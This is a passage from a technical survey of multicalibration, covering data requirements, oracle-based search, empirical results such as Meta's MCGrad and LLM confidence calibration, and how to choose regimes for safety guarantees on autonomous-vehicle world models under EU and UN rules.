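Fixing the random choices in advance is harmless if every state is rare, because the errors average out over many states. It fails at junctions A and B, where any fixed assignment of 1/3 and 2/3 has a calibration error of at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth therefore use part of the data to build a confidence interval for the harm rate at each state that recurs. The randomised model can output only probabilities in or near that interval, which narrows as visits accumulate, and the algorithm fixes the random choices afterwards. At A and B, the intervals would soon shrink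 towards 0 and 1. The best earlier method without randomness needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ cases, or a trillion for an error of 1 percentage point, and the new one needs a million.

### Searching a family too large to list

A family of regimes can require a manageable amount of data but too much computing time. Suppose a state has 100 yes-or-no attributes and the family contains every regime defined by the values of four of them. A computer can check all of these roughly 63 million regimes one by one. If each regime is instead defined by ten attributes, the family has about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ members. The logarithm of the family's size, which governs how much data is needed, roughly doubles, while the work of checking every regime grows by a factor of about 280 million.

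A faster method would have to find a miscalibrated regime without listing every regime. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to a known problem, *weak agnostic learning*. In this problem, each case has a label, and some rule in a given class agrees with the labels noticeably better than chance. The task is to find a rule, inside or outside the class, that also does better than chance. "Agnostic" means no rule has to fit perfectly.

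The algorithm turns the search for a bad regime into this problem by labeling each case with the difference between its outcome and its stated probability. A regime with a large gap then correlates with the labels, and the algorithm can use any rule the learner finds to improve the model. Conversely, if some regime correlates with a set of labels, the predictions of a model that is multicalibrated for those labels must also correlate with them, so the model solves the learning problem.

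Weak agnostic learning is hard for many classes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are families $\mathcal{G}$ for which every multicalibration algorithm needs at least $|\mathcal{G}|^t$ time, for some constant $t > 0$.

Many practical families have enough structure for a good search procedure. Theorists represent such a procedure by an *ERM oracle*, where ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, or choosing the rule that does best on the data. The oracle receives cases $x_i$ with positive or negative weights $u_i$ and returns the regime that maximises

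$$\sum_i u_i\, h(x_i),$$

where $h(x)$ is $+1$ inside the regime and $-1$ outside. This is the same task as training a classifier on weighted examples. If the weights are outcomes minus stated probabilities, the oracle returns the regime that best separates understated risks from overstated ones.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor) gives an algorithm that uses about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases, where $d$ is the family's VC dimension. Earlier oracle-based methods needed $1/\varepsilon^7$ or more. A learner that can list the family, or a finite set of regimes that approximates it, needs only $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$ cases. For the earlier family of thresholds on 20 sensor readings ($d = 21$) and an error of 1 percentage point, the oracle method needs about 21 million cases, while a learner with a list needs about 1.2 million.

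Okoroafor proves that when $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$, learners that make a reasonable number of calls to the oracle need the extra data. The proof uses families in which a few informative regimes are hidden among exponentially many random ones. Unless the learner already knows the hidden pattern, some random regime always scores at least as well as the informative ones, and the oracle returns that regime. The learner then has to discover the pattern from outcomes. With $d$ at 10,000 and an error of 1 point, the learner needs 100 times as many cases, ten billion instead of 100 million. These families are artificial, and the result doesn't show that any particular practical family is this hard.

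"Efficient" here means that the number of steps grows polynomially, but that number can still be far too large. The algorithm makes about $d/\varepsilon^6$ calls to the oracle, or about 20 trillion in the example with 20 sensors, and each call may fit a classifier to millions of cases. The theorem also requires the oracle's answers to be almost perfect. Each regime it returns must have a sum within 1 of the best possible, which ordinary classifier training does not guarantee.

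### What the rates mean for a rare regime

A mass-weighted error reveals little about a rare regime unless the error is tiny. If a regime has a mass of 1% and the model gives a single probability throughout it, a gap of 1 percentage point adds only $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ to the error. To rule out a larger gap, the learner has to reach $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, which requires $10^{12}$ cases at the worst-case rate. A million cars, each recording one junction a minute, day and night, would take nearly two years to collect that many.

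Estimating the harm rate in one named regime is far easier. If the rate is 5%, the standard error of an estimate from $N$ cases in the regime is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/N}$, which is 1 percentage point at $N = 475$. If 1% of all cases fall in the regime, collecting 475 of them takes about 47,500 random cases.

The rich family therefore needs about 21 million times as much data. A factor of 10,000 comes from the rate changing from $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Another factor of 100 comes from the general rate including chance variation in all the cases, when only 1% of them fall in the named regime. The remaining factor of 21 arises because ignoring the constants in the rate overstates how much outcomes with a 5% harm rate vary.

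The figure of $10^{12}$ is probably too pessimistic for the algorithm itself. One step of the proof in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* bounds the accumulated error in each regime and level set by roughly the square root of the number of visits. If the model uses 100 different probabilities, this implies an average gap of about 1 point after a million visits to the regime, or $10^8$ random cases. This bound applies to the predictions the algorithm makes while it learns, but for the finished model the paper proves only the mass-weighted version.

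Hébert-Johnson and colleagues did prove a bound on the gap itself. For a tolerance $\alpha$ and regimes with a mass of at least $\gamma$, their algorithm needs about

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{G}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

cases. With both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ at 1%, that is $10^{14}$, even before the logarithm.

### Worst cases and ordinary data

The lower bounds show that some families and distributions require this much data, but typical ones may need less. The hard family for the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ bound consists of scattered bands of states that no engineer would list. The family is small only when $\varepsilon$ is extremely small. On the smallest grid the construction allows, which has 16 states, the formula for the family's size gives about 248,000 regimes, more than the 65,536 subsets that 16 states have.

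Structure in the data can make the task much easier. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a model close to the true probabilities is automatically multicalibrated for every family. With a correct formula that has $d$ unknown coefficients, like the earlier one for braking, a learner needs only about $d/\varepsilon^2$ cases to get that close. Multicalibration can also need little data and computation when a coarse model suffices. In the earlier junction example, the regimes "all", "night" and "wet" create only four cells, so estimating four rates is enough.

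The upper bounds hold for any distribution, but they require independent cases, and real data can violate this assumption. A thousand video frames from one drive on one wet night provide much less information than one frame from each of a thousand separate drives.

### A short list with targeted data

Developers who can name the dangerous regimes can collect targeted data from them. Twenty regimes with harm rates near 5% would take $20 \times 475 = 9{,}500$ targeted cases, or fewer if the regimes overlap. This number does not grow as the regimes become rarer. A regime that makes up 0.01% of cases would take 4.75 million random cases but still only 475 targeted ones. If the model gives several probabilities within a regime, each probability needs its own set of cases.

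Collecting extra data on wet nights does not distort the harm rate measured there, because it selects cases by their state and not by their outcome, as oversampling collisions does. The extra cases still have to resemble those the policy will encounter, and a wet test track may not resemble a wet city street.

A short list of regimes does not protect against recognisable dangers that nobody named. These include intersections of the listed regimes, where errors can cancel, as in the junction example.

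Developers can recover some of this protection by searching a rich family with a looser tolerance. A million cases would be enough to reduce the error to 1 point, which rules out a 20-point gap in any group that makes up more than 5% of cases. But this tolerance would miss the gap at pedestrian crossings where a parked van hides the pavement. These crossings make up 1% of cases and have a gap of 4.8 points, so they add only 0.05 points to the error. At the worst-case rate, getting the error below that level would take about nine billion cases. A developer who had thought of parked vans could examine 100 such approaches and expect about five collisions, compared with the 0.2 the model predicts.

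## Does multicalibration improve real models?

The theorems give worst-case data requirements, so they don't show how much a correction improves an ordinary model on ordinary data. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad comparison in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* and found that multicalibration made little difference for many of the models they tried.

### The first broad comparison

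Hansen and colleagues used five tabular datasets about people (covering income, credit, mortgages, marketing and medical care), two text datasets and two image datasets. In each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping regimes, such as "married and over 60", each covering more than 0.5% of the data. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times with different settings and judged the results by the calibration error in the worst regime.

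The experiments included the original multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a newer family of algorithms by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, and simple recalibration methods that ignore the regimes. One of these simple methods, isotonic regression, fits a rising step function that maps each stated probability to a new one.

The table gives the worst regime's error, in percentage points, on the smallest dataset, which covers the medical care of about 11,000 people.

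| Starting model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Newer algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| Decision tree | 16.6 | 18.6 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15.5 |

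The three models at the top were already fairly well calibrated, and no correction clearly improved them. The other three had larger errors and improved more. Isotonic regression produced most of the improvement for naive Bayes. Since it cannot fix errors that cancel out between regimes, most of the naive Bayes error must have been common to many regimes.

The original algorithm has the same result in every row, with an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with about 86% for the better starting models. This is probably because the selected setting used all the training data for the correction and none for the starting model.

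The better models gained at most about one point on three of the other four tables, but three to seven points on the mortgage data, where ordinary training had left larger errors.

Ordinary training can produce good multicalibration because it minimises a loss. Removing a large calibration gap in a large regime lowers that loss noticeably, so a flexible model trained on enough data should already have removed it. Correcting a gap in a rare regime barely lowers the loss, as with the hidden pavements, so good calibration in large regimes is weak evidence of good calibration in rare ones.

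Results were better on images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst regime's error in five of six experiments. For a model that detects tumours in tissue images, the error fell from about 7 points to 2. For a model that rates the toxicity of online comments, it fell from 6.0 to 4.3, but isotonic regression reduced it to 3.2. Isotonic regression, which needs no tuning, helped in four of the six experiments.

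Multicalibration can do little for a model whose calibration error is already small. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports a test on photographs of faces in which the classifier's average calibration error was 1 point. The multicalibration step did not change the errors in the classifier's predictions. Two simple recalibration methods raised the average error slightly, but by no more than it varied between training runs.

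Multicalibration also needs data that could otherwise be used to train the model. For a neural network on the mortgage records, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-regime error when they kept 40% of the training data for the correction. Accuracy was highest when they kept only 10%, about two percentage points above its level at 40%. Reusing the training data for the correction avoids holding any back, but a neural network often fits those data so closely that they can't be used to find its errors. On the credit data, reuse raised the worst regime's error by 5 to 10 points for many models. The algorithms were also sensitive to their settings, and a full search of those settings with 100,000 cases took one to two hours for each model.

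### Correction with boosted trees

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of the same name that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. Developers name the features that could define a regime, without having to list the regimes themselves. MCGrad uses *gradient boosting*, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones.

1. Split the data into a training part and a validation part.
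2. Give the boosted trees the features of each case and the model's current probability for it.
3. Train the trees to reduce the logarithmic loss, and add their output to the model's log-odds.
4. Multiply the new log-odds by a constant, usually close to 1, that minimises the training loss. This makes up for the deliberately small steps that boosting takes.
5. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities. Stop when another round would raise the loss on the validation part, then repeat the chosen number of rounds on all the data.

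Because the current probability is one of the features, a tree can split on whether the road is wet, whether it is night, and whether the stated risk is below 3%. Each leaf then combines a regime with a range of stated probabilities, and these combinations are the sets that have to be checked for multicalibration. Each round changes the probabilities and therefore the sets, so the method needs several rounds. If the first round raises the validation loss, MCGrad returns the original model unchanged.

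*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on the training data, this process converges. If the trees fit well enough, the smallest change between successive rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, and the multicalibration error shrinks with it.

The paper bounds the error on new data by roughly $(p/n)^{1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $p$ the number of possible trees. Halving this bound takes 64 times as much data. The number of rounds should grow like $(n/p)^{1/3}$, because with too many rounds the model starts to fit chance patterns. The bound assumes that each tree's output changes smoothly with the stated probability, which is not true of ordinary trees with sharp thresholds, so it is only a rough guide to MCGrad's behaviour. However, early stopping was also necessary in the paper's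 experiments.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on logistic regression models across 11 public datasets of 11,000 to 3.2 million cases. They measured the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any regime, relative to the variation expected by chance. Over a large collection of automatically generated regimes, MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm.

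On the short lists of regimes that Hansen and colleagues had used, the average reduction was 54% for MCGrad, 36% for the original algorithm, and 51% for a method based on a single round of boosted trees. The other two methods received the list of regimes, while MCGrad received only the features that define them.

The method is also fast. With 1,000 regimes, it added about 20 microseconds to each prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm.

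The results from live systems come from two platforms at Meta. On one, Tax and colleagues ran A/B tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a simple recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve. The MCGrad versions of 24 models did significantly better, and Meta adopted them.

On the other platform, MCGrad improved the logarithmic loss for 88.7% of 120 models, by a median of 1.4%. In a later period, it improved the loss for 80.3% of 65 models, by a median of 0.9%.

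Some models got worse. In the worst tenth of models, overall calibration error rose by at least 8% in the earlier period and at least 26% in the later one. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations. That explanation is plausible, but a safety guarantee also has to hold when the population changes.

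Most of the researchers who developed MCGrad work at Meta, which gives them an interest in its success. The A/B tests are still strong evidence that it improves predictions, because they used live traffic and models already in service. They are weaker evidence about calibration within regimes, because the published results from live systems cover overall calibration, loss and ranking quality, but not the error in any regime. The tasks are also ordinary web-scale classification, which is very different from predicting rare physical harm.

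### Confidence in a language model's answers

A language model's confidence can be right on average but wrong on particular subjects. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals.

Questions don't come already sorted into regimes, so they created regimes by grouping similar prompts and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They also found that the original algorithm overfits when few cases share both a regime and a stated probability. They addressed this by correcting together all the cases in a regime whose stated probability is at or below some threshold, or all those at or above it, which gives each estimate more data.

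In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) added regimes based on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer questions from four benchmarks. They then asked the same model whether each answer was correct and turned its probabilities of "True" and "False" into a starting score.

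One kind of regime was a topic, found by grouping similar questions, and each benchmark had 27 to 42 overlapping topics. The other kind was based on ten yes-or-no questions about the written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or treats several answers as plausible. Another language model, Gemma4-31B, answered these questions after reading only the reasoning.

The table gives Brier scores on roughly 3,000 to 4,000 new answers per benchmark, with the average squared gap in the worst topic in brackets. Lower is better for both.

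| Regimes used for correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 (0.382) | 0.359 (0.534) | 0.294 (0.328) | 0.382 (0.748) |
| All answers together | 0.137 (0.061) | 0.184 (0.133) | 0.209 (0.084) | 0.148 (0.436) |
| Topics | 0.127 (0.031) | 0.163 (0.066) | 0.185 (0.046) | 0.114 (0.090) |
| Reasoning | 0.113 (0.029) | 0.141 (0.092) | 0.164 (0.057) | 0.125 (0.192) |
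| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 (0.030) | 0.139 (0.058) | 0.163 (0.066) | 0.109 (0.096) |

On PopQA, recalibrating all answers together greatly improved calibration on average but left a gap of 66 percentage points in the worst topic (a squared gap of 0.436). Recalibrating by topic reduced the worst-topic gap to 30 points.

Adding the reasoning regimes to the topics improved the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15%, because some calibration errors had cancelled out within topics. For example, among computer-security answers with a topic-corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76% and 75% were correct. But only 50% were correct when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 91% of the rest.

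The errors in the worst topics are uncertain because the topics can be small. A topic with 1% of the MMLU answers has about 41, spread over ten confidence ranges. Chance alone could then produce a squared gap of about 0.03, as large as the error that remained on MMLU after correction.

Adding regimes can also make a model worse. In an example adapted from Fedorova and colleagues, three kinds of question are equally common. The true chances of a correct answer are 100%, 0% and 60%, and the starting scores are 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only regime contains the first two kinds, the algorithm corrects their scores to 100% and 0%.

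If we add a regime that contains all the questions, the most valuable correction becomes raising every score of 20% to 80%, the average accuracy on the first and third kinds. All three kinds then have a score of 80%. The algorithm stops because the remaining gaps are within the example's loose tolerance, even though the model never answers the second kind correctly.

Something similar may have happened in a test on detecting unsafe responses. Correcting by topic and ten reasoning questions left a squared calibration gap of 0.062 in the worst topic. When five safety questions were added, the overall Brier score improved from 0.106 to 0.102, but the gap in the worst topic rose to 0.106. That increase could be due to chance.

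### Why the results differ

Tax and colleagues present their results as contradicting Hansen and colleagues, who found that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. The results conflict less when we account for dataset size. MCGrad reduced its measure of error by only 3% on the medical data and 4% on the 30,000 credit records. Its largest reduction, 93%, came on one of the two largest datasets, which have 3.2 million records each. Both studies therefore found little benefit on small tabular datasets. Large datasets allow a method to estimate gaps in many regimes without mistaking random variation for miscalibration.

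The improvement also depends on the starting model. Logistic regression cannot represent an interaction between two features unless someone adds it, so boosted trees may improve it just because they are more flexible. This cannot fully explain the A/B test results, because the starting models there were already boosted trees. The raw language-model scores were very poor forecasts. On PopQA, where 21% of the answers were correct, a constant forecast of 21% would have had a Brier score of 0.17, less than half that of the raw scores. Multicalibration still improved on the scores corrected over all answers together, which are a fairer baseline.

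Any correction also needs information that distinguishes the regimes. In simulations, Ye and Li found that trees removed much more error than constant shifts when nobody had specified the groups. But even trees removed almost no error when they lacked the variables that defined the groups. The reasoning regimes probably helped because the starting score had not fully used the information in the written reasoning.

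A correction that works on one dataset may not work on another. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on each of four benchmarks and tested them on the other three. Corrections based on both topics and reasoning beat those based on topics alone in all 12 combinations, and beat the uncorrected scores in 11. Corrections based on topics alone did worse than no correction in three combinations. In one of these, corrections fitted on PopQA worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432. The model answers 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of PopQA questions, so the corrections made its confidence on MMLU far too low.

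Multicalibration is not designed for such a change, in which similar cases have different outcomes. Even when only the mix of cases changes, the bound Ye and Li prove on the average error is weaker when a policy moves into a smaller regime.

### Rare harms and world models

None of these studies corrected a world model's probabilities or let a planner use corrected probabilities to choose actions. Their models each make a single prediction about a recorded case or a finished answer. A planner that searches among many actions would also face the optimizer's curse.

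The outcomes were also common, occurring in 12% to 75% of cases in the public datasets used to test MCGrad. A regime with 0.5% of the medical data contains about 55 people, of whom about nine would have the outcome at the average rate. At 0.2%, the collision rate in the driving example, the expected number would be about 0.1.

The remaining errors would be far too large for predicting rare harms. An error of 2 percentage points in the worst regime is good for a tumour detector, but it is ten times a stated collision risk of 0.2%.

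MCGrad was built for common outcomes, and one of its safeguards against fitting chance patterns can make it fail on rare ones. By default, the safeguard requires the sum of $p(x)(1-p(x))$ over the cases at the end of each branch to be at least 20. When $p(x)$ is small, this sum is roughly the number of harms the model expects there.

Suppose a log of 100,000 approaches to pedestrian crossings includes 1,000 with a hidden pavement. The model predicts two collisions among these, but about 50 happen. This is overwhelming evidence of an error, yet the sum is only 2, so no branch could initially isolate these approaches. A branch could raise the predicted risk for a larger group that includes them, but this would also raise it for approaches that don't need the correction. If the model had correctly predicted a risk of 5%, the sum would be 47.5 and the rule would allow the branch. The safeguard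 is therefore strictest where the model most understates the risk. Developers can lower the threshold, but the trees would then be more likely to fit chance patterns elsewhere.

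## Which regimes should be checked?

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only on the regimes in the chosen family, and the theorems do not help with the choice. Developers can start from known hazards, how a controller will use the model, the decisions that depend on its probabilities, or errors in past data. None of these is enough alone, because each misses dangers that another would reveal.

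### Starting from hazards

Safety engineers already draw up lists of dangerous situations, and developers can turn such a list into regimes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles in the EU, describes how to make one. The manufacturer declares an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which it designed the vehicle. From this domain it derives scenarios of ordinary traffic, critical situations such as heavy rain or low sun that dazzles the cameras, and failures of the vehicle's own parts. Some scenarios can come from recorded data and others from experts who search for hazards systematically. The regulation gives this example for ordinary traffic, condensed here:

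| Object | Events |
|---|---|
| Other vehicle | Slows, stops or accelerates ahead; turns; changes lanes; cuts in or out; enters the road; drifts over from the opposite or adjacent lane |
| Pedestrian | Crosses at a crossing or elsewhere; walks beside the road |
| Cyclist | Rides in the same lane, the next lane, a cycle lane or beside the road; crosses at a crossing |
| Animal | Stands in the lane; moves into or out of it; is in the next lane or at the roadside |
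| Debris | Lies in the lane |
| Other moving object, such as a shopping trolley | Stands in the lane; moves into or out of it |

That makes 25 combinations, not counting signs and signals. Splitting each combination by day or night and by dry, wet or icy roads gives 150 regimes.

The regulation refers to established hazard analysis methods for critical situations and failures. One method, the fault tree, starts with a harm and works backwards through its possible causes. For example, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing if the pedestrian steps out and the car can't stop in time. The car may fail to stop because the road is slippery, the brakes are weak, or it detects the pedestrian too late. Darkness, glare or a parked van could delay detection. Each of these causes suggests a regime to check, so a careful team could have found the hidden pavements without any collision data.

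Scenarios have to be redefined by what is known at prediction time before they can serve as regimes. "Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing" describes an event that may not have happened yet when the model makes its prediction. If developers check only the cases in which the pedestrian did step out, even a perfect model will seem to understate the risk, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. The corresponding regime is "pedestrian standing at the kerb", whether or not the pedestrian then steps out. Lists drawn from crash records need even more care. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios* (2019) defines 36 scenarios that preceded crashes in the United States. Developers can use them to choose regimes, but a calibration check also has to include all the times the same situation ended safely.

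The EU regulation requires evidence that the vehicle will not increase risk compared with a human driver, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This requirement resembles multicalibration, but it compares levels of risk and does not require a model's probabilities to be correct.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved similar rules in June, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One of the two sets of rules is still a draft, and a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object.

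Aviation is a less useful template. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's approach to certifying AI depends on a defined operating domain, but developers have no further guidance on how to define one. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) characterise the domain through data, whereas the approach for road vehicles is based on scenarios.

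A list of hazards contains only those that somebody thought of. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a working document from the French transport ministry, states that the general methods for generating scenarios cannot verify that every foreseeable scenario is included. When the ministry asked experts to imagine scenarios at a seminar in September 2024, they came up with some that were not on the existing lists. The document therefore treats a regulator's list as a test of the manufacturer's own work. If the manufacturer has overlooked a listed scenario that applies to its vehicle, the regulator has reason to suspect that the manufacturer has not considered everything foreseeable.

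Under the same document, manufacturers would identify the most severe cases in each family of scenarios, on the reasoning that a vehicle that responds safely to those will respond safely to milder ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to calibration, because a model can be well calibrated in a blizzard and poorly calibrated in drizzle.

### Starting from the guarantee

Hazard lists take no account of how often a particular controller will meet each hazard. To include this, let $w(x)$ be how often the controller meets state $x$, divided by how often $x$ occurs in the data. A weight of 6 means six times as often. Any average over the controller's states is then a weighted average over the data, $E_\pi[f(X)] = E[w(X)f(X)]$, so the amount by which a guarantee understates the real harm is

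$$E_\pi[\,p^*(X) - p(X)\,] = E[\,w(X)\,(p^*(X) - p(X))\,] = E[\,w(X)\,(Y - p(X))\,].$$

The last step replaces the unknown true probability with the observed outcome. This works because the outcomes at a given state average $p^*(x)$ and all cases at that state have the same weight. The guarantee is therefore exact on average whenever the model is unbiased against $w$, meaning that this weighted error is zero. Developers can estimate the error from records. The derivation assumes that each state is as dangerous on the road as it was in the data, and that the controller never enters states missing from the data, where $w$ would be infinite.

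The multiaccurate model from the junction example was right on average over all approaches, over those at night and over those on wet roads, but its predictions on wet nights were about half the true risk. Suppose two fleets plan to use it. A bus service makes half its approaches at night, with the usual mix of wet and dry roads. A taxi service gets many of its calls on wet nights.

| Kind of approach | Share of data | True minus stated risk | Weight for buses | Weight for taxis |
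|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 60% | +0.55 points | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Day, wet | 20% | −1.65 points | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Night, dry | 15% | −2.2 points | 2.5 | 2 |
| Night, wet | 5% | +6.6 points | 2.5 | 6 |
| **Certified risk** | | | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| **Real risk** | | | 3.1% | 5.3% |

The weight for buses is 0.625 everywhere, plus 1.875 at night. Since the model is unbiased over all cases and over night cases, it is also unbiased against this weight, and the certificate is exact. The weight for taxis is 0.5 everywhere, plus 1.5 at night, plus another 4 on wet nights. Only the extra 4 causes an error. That error is 4 × 5% × 6.6 ≈ 1.3 points, which is the whole difference between the certified and the real risk. So the taxi service needs to include "wet night" in its family of regimes, but the bus service doesn't if it only has to certify average harm.

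The state $x$ includes the action, so the weight also depends on what the controller does. The weight is zero for logged cases in which the driver took an action that the controller would have rejected, and it jumps wherever the controller switches actions. This suggests one regime for each action, such as "the controller would drive on". Developers can find the cases in each regime by running the controller on the recorded situations and keeping those in which the driver took the same action.

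If the controller drives on whenever the stated risk is below a limit, marginal calibration already covers the cases where it drives on, because all cases with the same stated risk get the same decision. But many planners' decisions also depend on other factors, such as time. Suppose that 1,000 logged approaches have a stated risk of 1% and ten of them ended in harm, so the stated risk is calibrated at that level. A planner drives on only where doing so saves more than ten seconds. This applies to 400 of the approaches, mostly on fast roads, and those 400 include eight of the ten that ended in harm. The real risk when this planner drives on is therefore 2%, twice the stated risk.

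This check is the most directly relevant to a guarantee because it measures the guarantee's error. But the weights are specific to one controller. If the developers correct the risk estimate for those 400 approaches to 2%, the planner may refuse some of them, which would change the weights. The developers then have to repeat the check, or prepare for such changes by including the weights of many plausible controllers in the family. They also need to know the weights, and estimating them from simulated driving in the world model assumes that the model correctly predicts which situations the controller will reach.

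The weighted error can also be zero because errors cancel. The bus service's certificate is correct, but its model's risk estimate for wet nights is still 7.4% when the true risk is 14%. That matters if the guarantee limits the risk of each action separately. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner's search determines which parts of a model matter most, but $w$ gives no weight to actions that the planner considers and rejects. An overstated risk could therefore make the planner reject the safest action available without affecting the weighted error.

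### Starting from decisions

Some errors make no difference to what anyone does. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define a form of calibration that ignores them. They consider a chosen set of decision-makers, each with a loss $\ell(y, a)$, the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and a rule $\delta$ that picks an action from the stated probability. The model is *decision calibrated* if, for every loss and rule in the set, the loss that the model predicts equals the real one on average:

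$$E\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(p(X)))\big] = E\big[\ell(Y, \delta(p(X)))\big],$$

where $\hat Y$ is a simulated outcome that equals 1 with probability $p(X)$. It follows that these decision-makers know in advance what loss to expect. They also cannot do better by adopting the rule of anyone else in the set.

For a yes-or-no harm, this is another weighted error. Let $D(a) = \ell(1,a) - \ell(0,a)$ be the amount at stake under action $a$. Subtracting one side of the condition from the other leaves

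$$E\big[D(\delta(p(X)))\,(Y - p(X))\big] = 0,$$

so each error counts in proportion to what is at stake. For example, if slowing down removes all danger, nothing is at stake when the car slows, and only errors in the cases where it drives on matter.

When a model predicts among many categories, such as types of skin lesion, the number of distinct predictions can grow exponentially with the number of categories, and so can the data needed to calibrate them all. If decision-makers choose among a limited number of actions, the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues needs an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the number of categories. The algorithm could suit a world model that predicts many possible outcomes for a controller with a few manoeuvres. In experiments on skin lesions and everyday photographs, it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

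*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines *calibration decision loss* as the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if each stated probability were replaced with the observed frequency. In the paper's example, it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast, so the expected calibration error is 20 percentage points. A person who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing from this miscalibration, because they would make the same choices with corrected forecasts. A person whose threshold is 30% would do better with corrected forecasts, because they now carry an umbrella on every day with a 40% forecast and don't need it on most of them.

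Hu and Wu prove that the decision loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. This range is very wide for rare harms. If the calibration error is 0.1 percentage points (0.001) and a collision counts as a loss of 1, the worst-case loss per approach could be from 0.000001 to 0.002. The upper figure equals the entire collision rate in the driving example.

The decision loss is also hard to measure. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite sample is enough to estimate it in general, because with many distinct stated probabilities, an arbitrary correction can fit almost any pattern of outcomes. Estimation becomes feasible if the corrected probability has to rise with the stated one, and isotonic regression then comes close to the best such correction for every decision-maker at once. Requiring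 only that similar stated probabilities receive similar corrections does not make estimation feasible.

A safety guarantee requires an accurate failure rate as well as good decisions. Suppose the forecasts in the umbrella example are 20% and 80%, but it rains on 40% and 60% of those days. The person with a threshold of 50% still makes the best available choices, but the forecasts imply that 20% of those choices will be wrong, when 40% actually are. A certificate based on these forecasts would therefore give half the true failure rate. Decision calibration would expose this error because it requires the expected loss to be correct, but a test of whether better actions were available would miss it.

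Both standards also cover only decisions that depend on the predicted probability. Zhao and colleagues caution that decision rules that use the state directly require multicalibration. The driving model that outputs 0.2% on every approach meets both standards perfectly. But if slowing down prevents a collision and causes a hundredth of the loss that a collision would, slowing wherever a van hides the pavement would reduce the total loss by a fifth.

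Decisions are therefore more useful for ranking regimes than for finding them. For each candidate regime, developers can ask what harm rate would change the controller's action and whether the true rate could plausibly be that high. Ma and colleagues propose a similar test for a single possible event. They hold the task, candidate actions and safety requirements fixed, add the event to the model's futures, and see whether the chosen action changes. If a possible pedestrian behind the van changes the best speed, the regime of hidden pavements is worth checking.

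### Starting from the data

Developers can also find candidate regimes by computing the residual $Y - p(X)$ for every recorded case and searching for groups in which it is positive on average, a method machine-learning engineers call slice discovery. MCGrad's trees search for such groups as part of the correction, and the topics for the language models' answers came from clustering.

It is often uncertain which cluster a case belongs to. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) treats the data as a mixture of populations. For example, a camera image might have a 70% chance of coming from the wet-road population and a 30% chance of coming from the dry one. Developers can assign it entirely to the wet group or count it as 0.7 of a wet case and 0.3 of a dry one.

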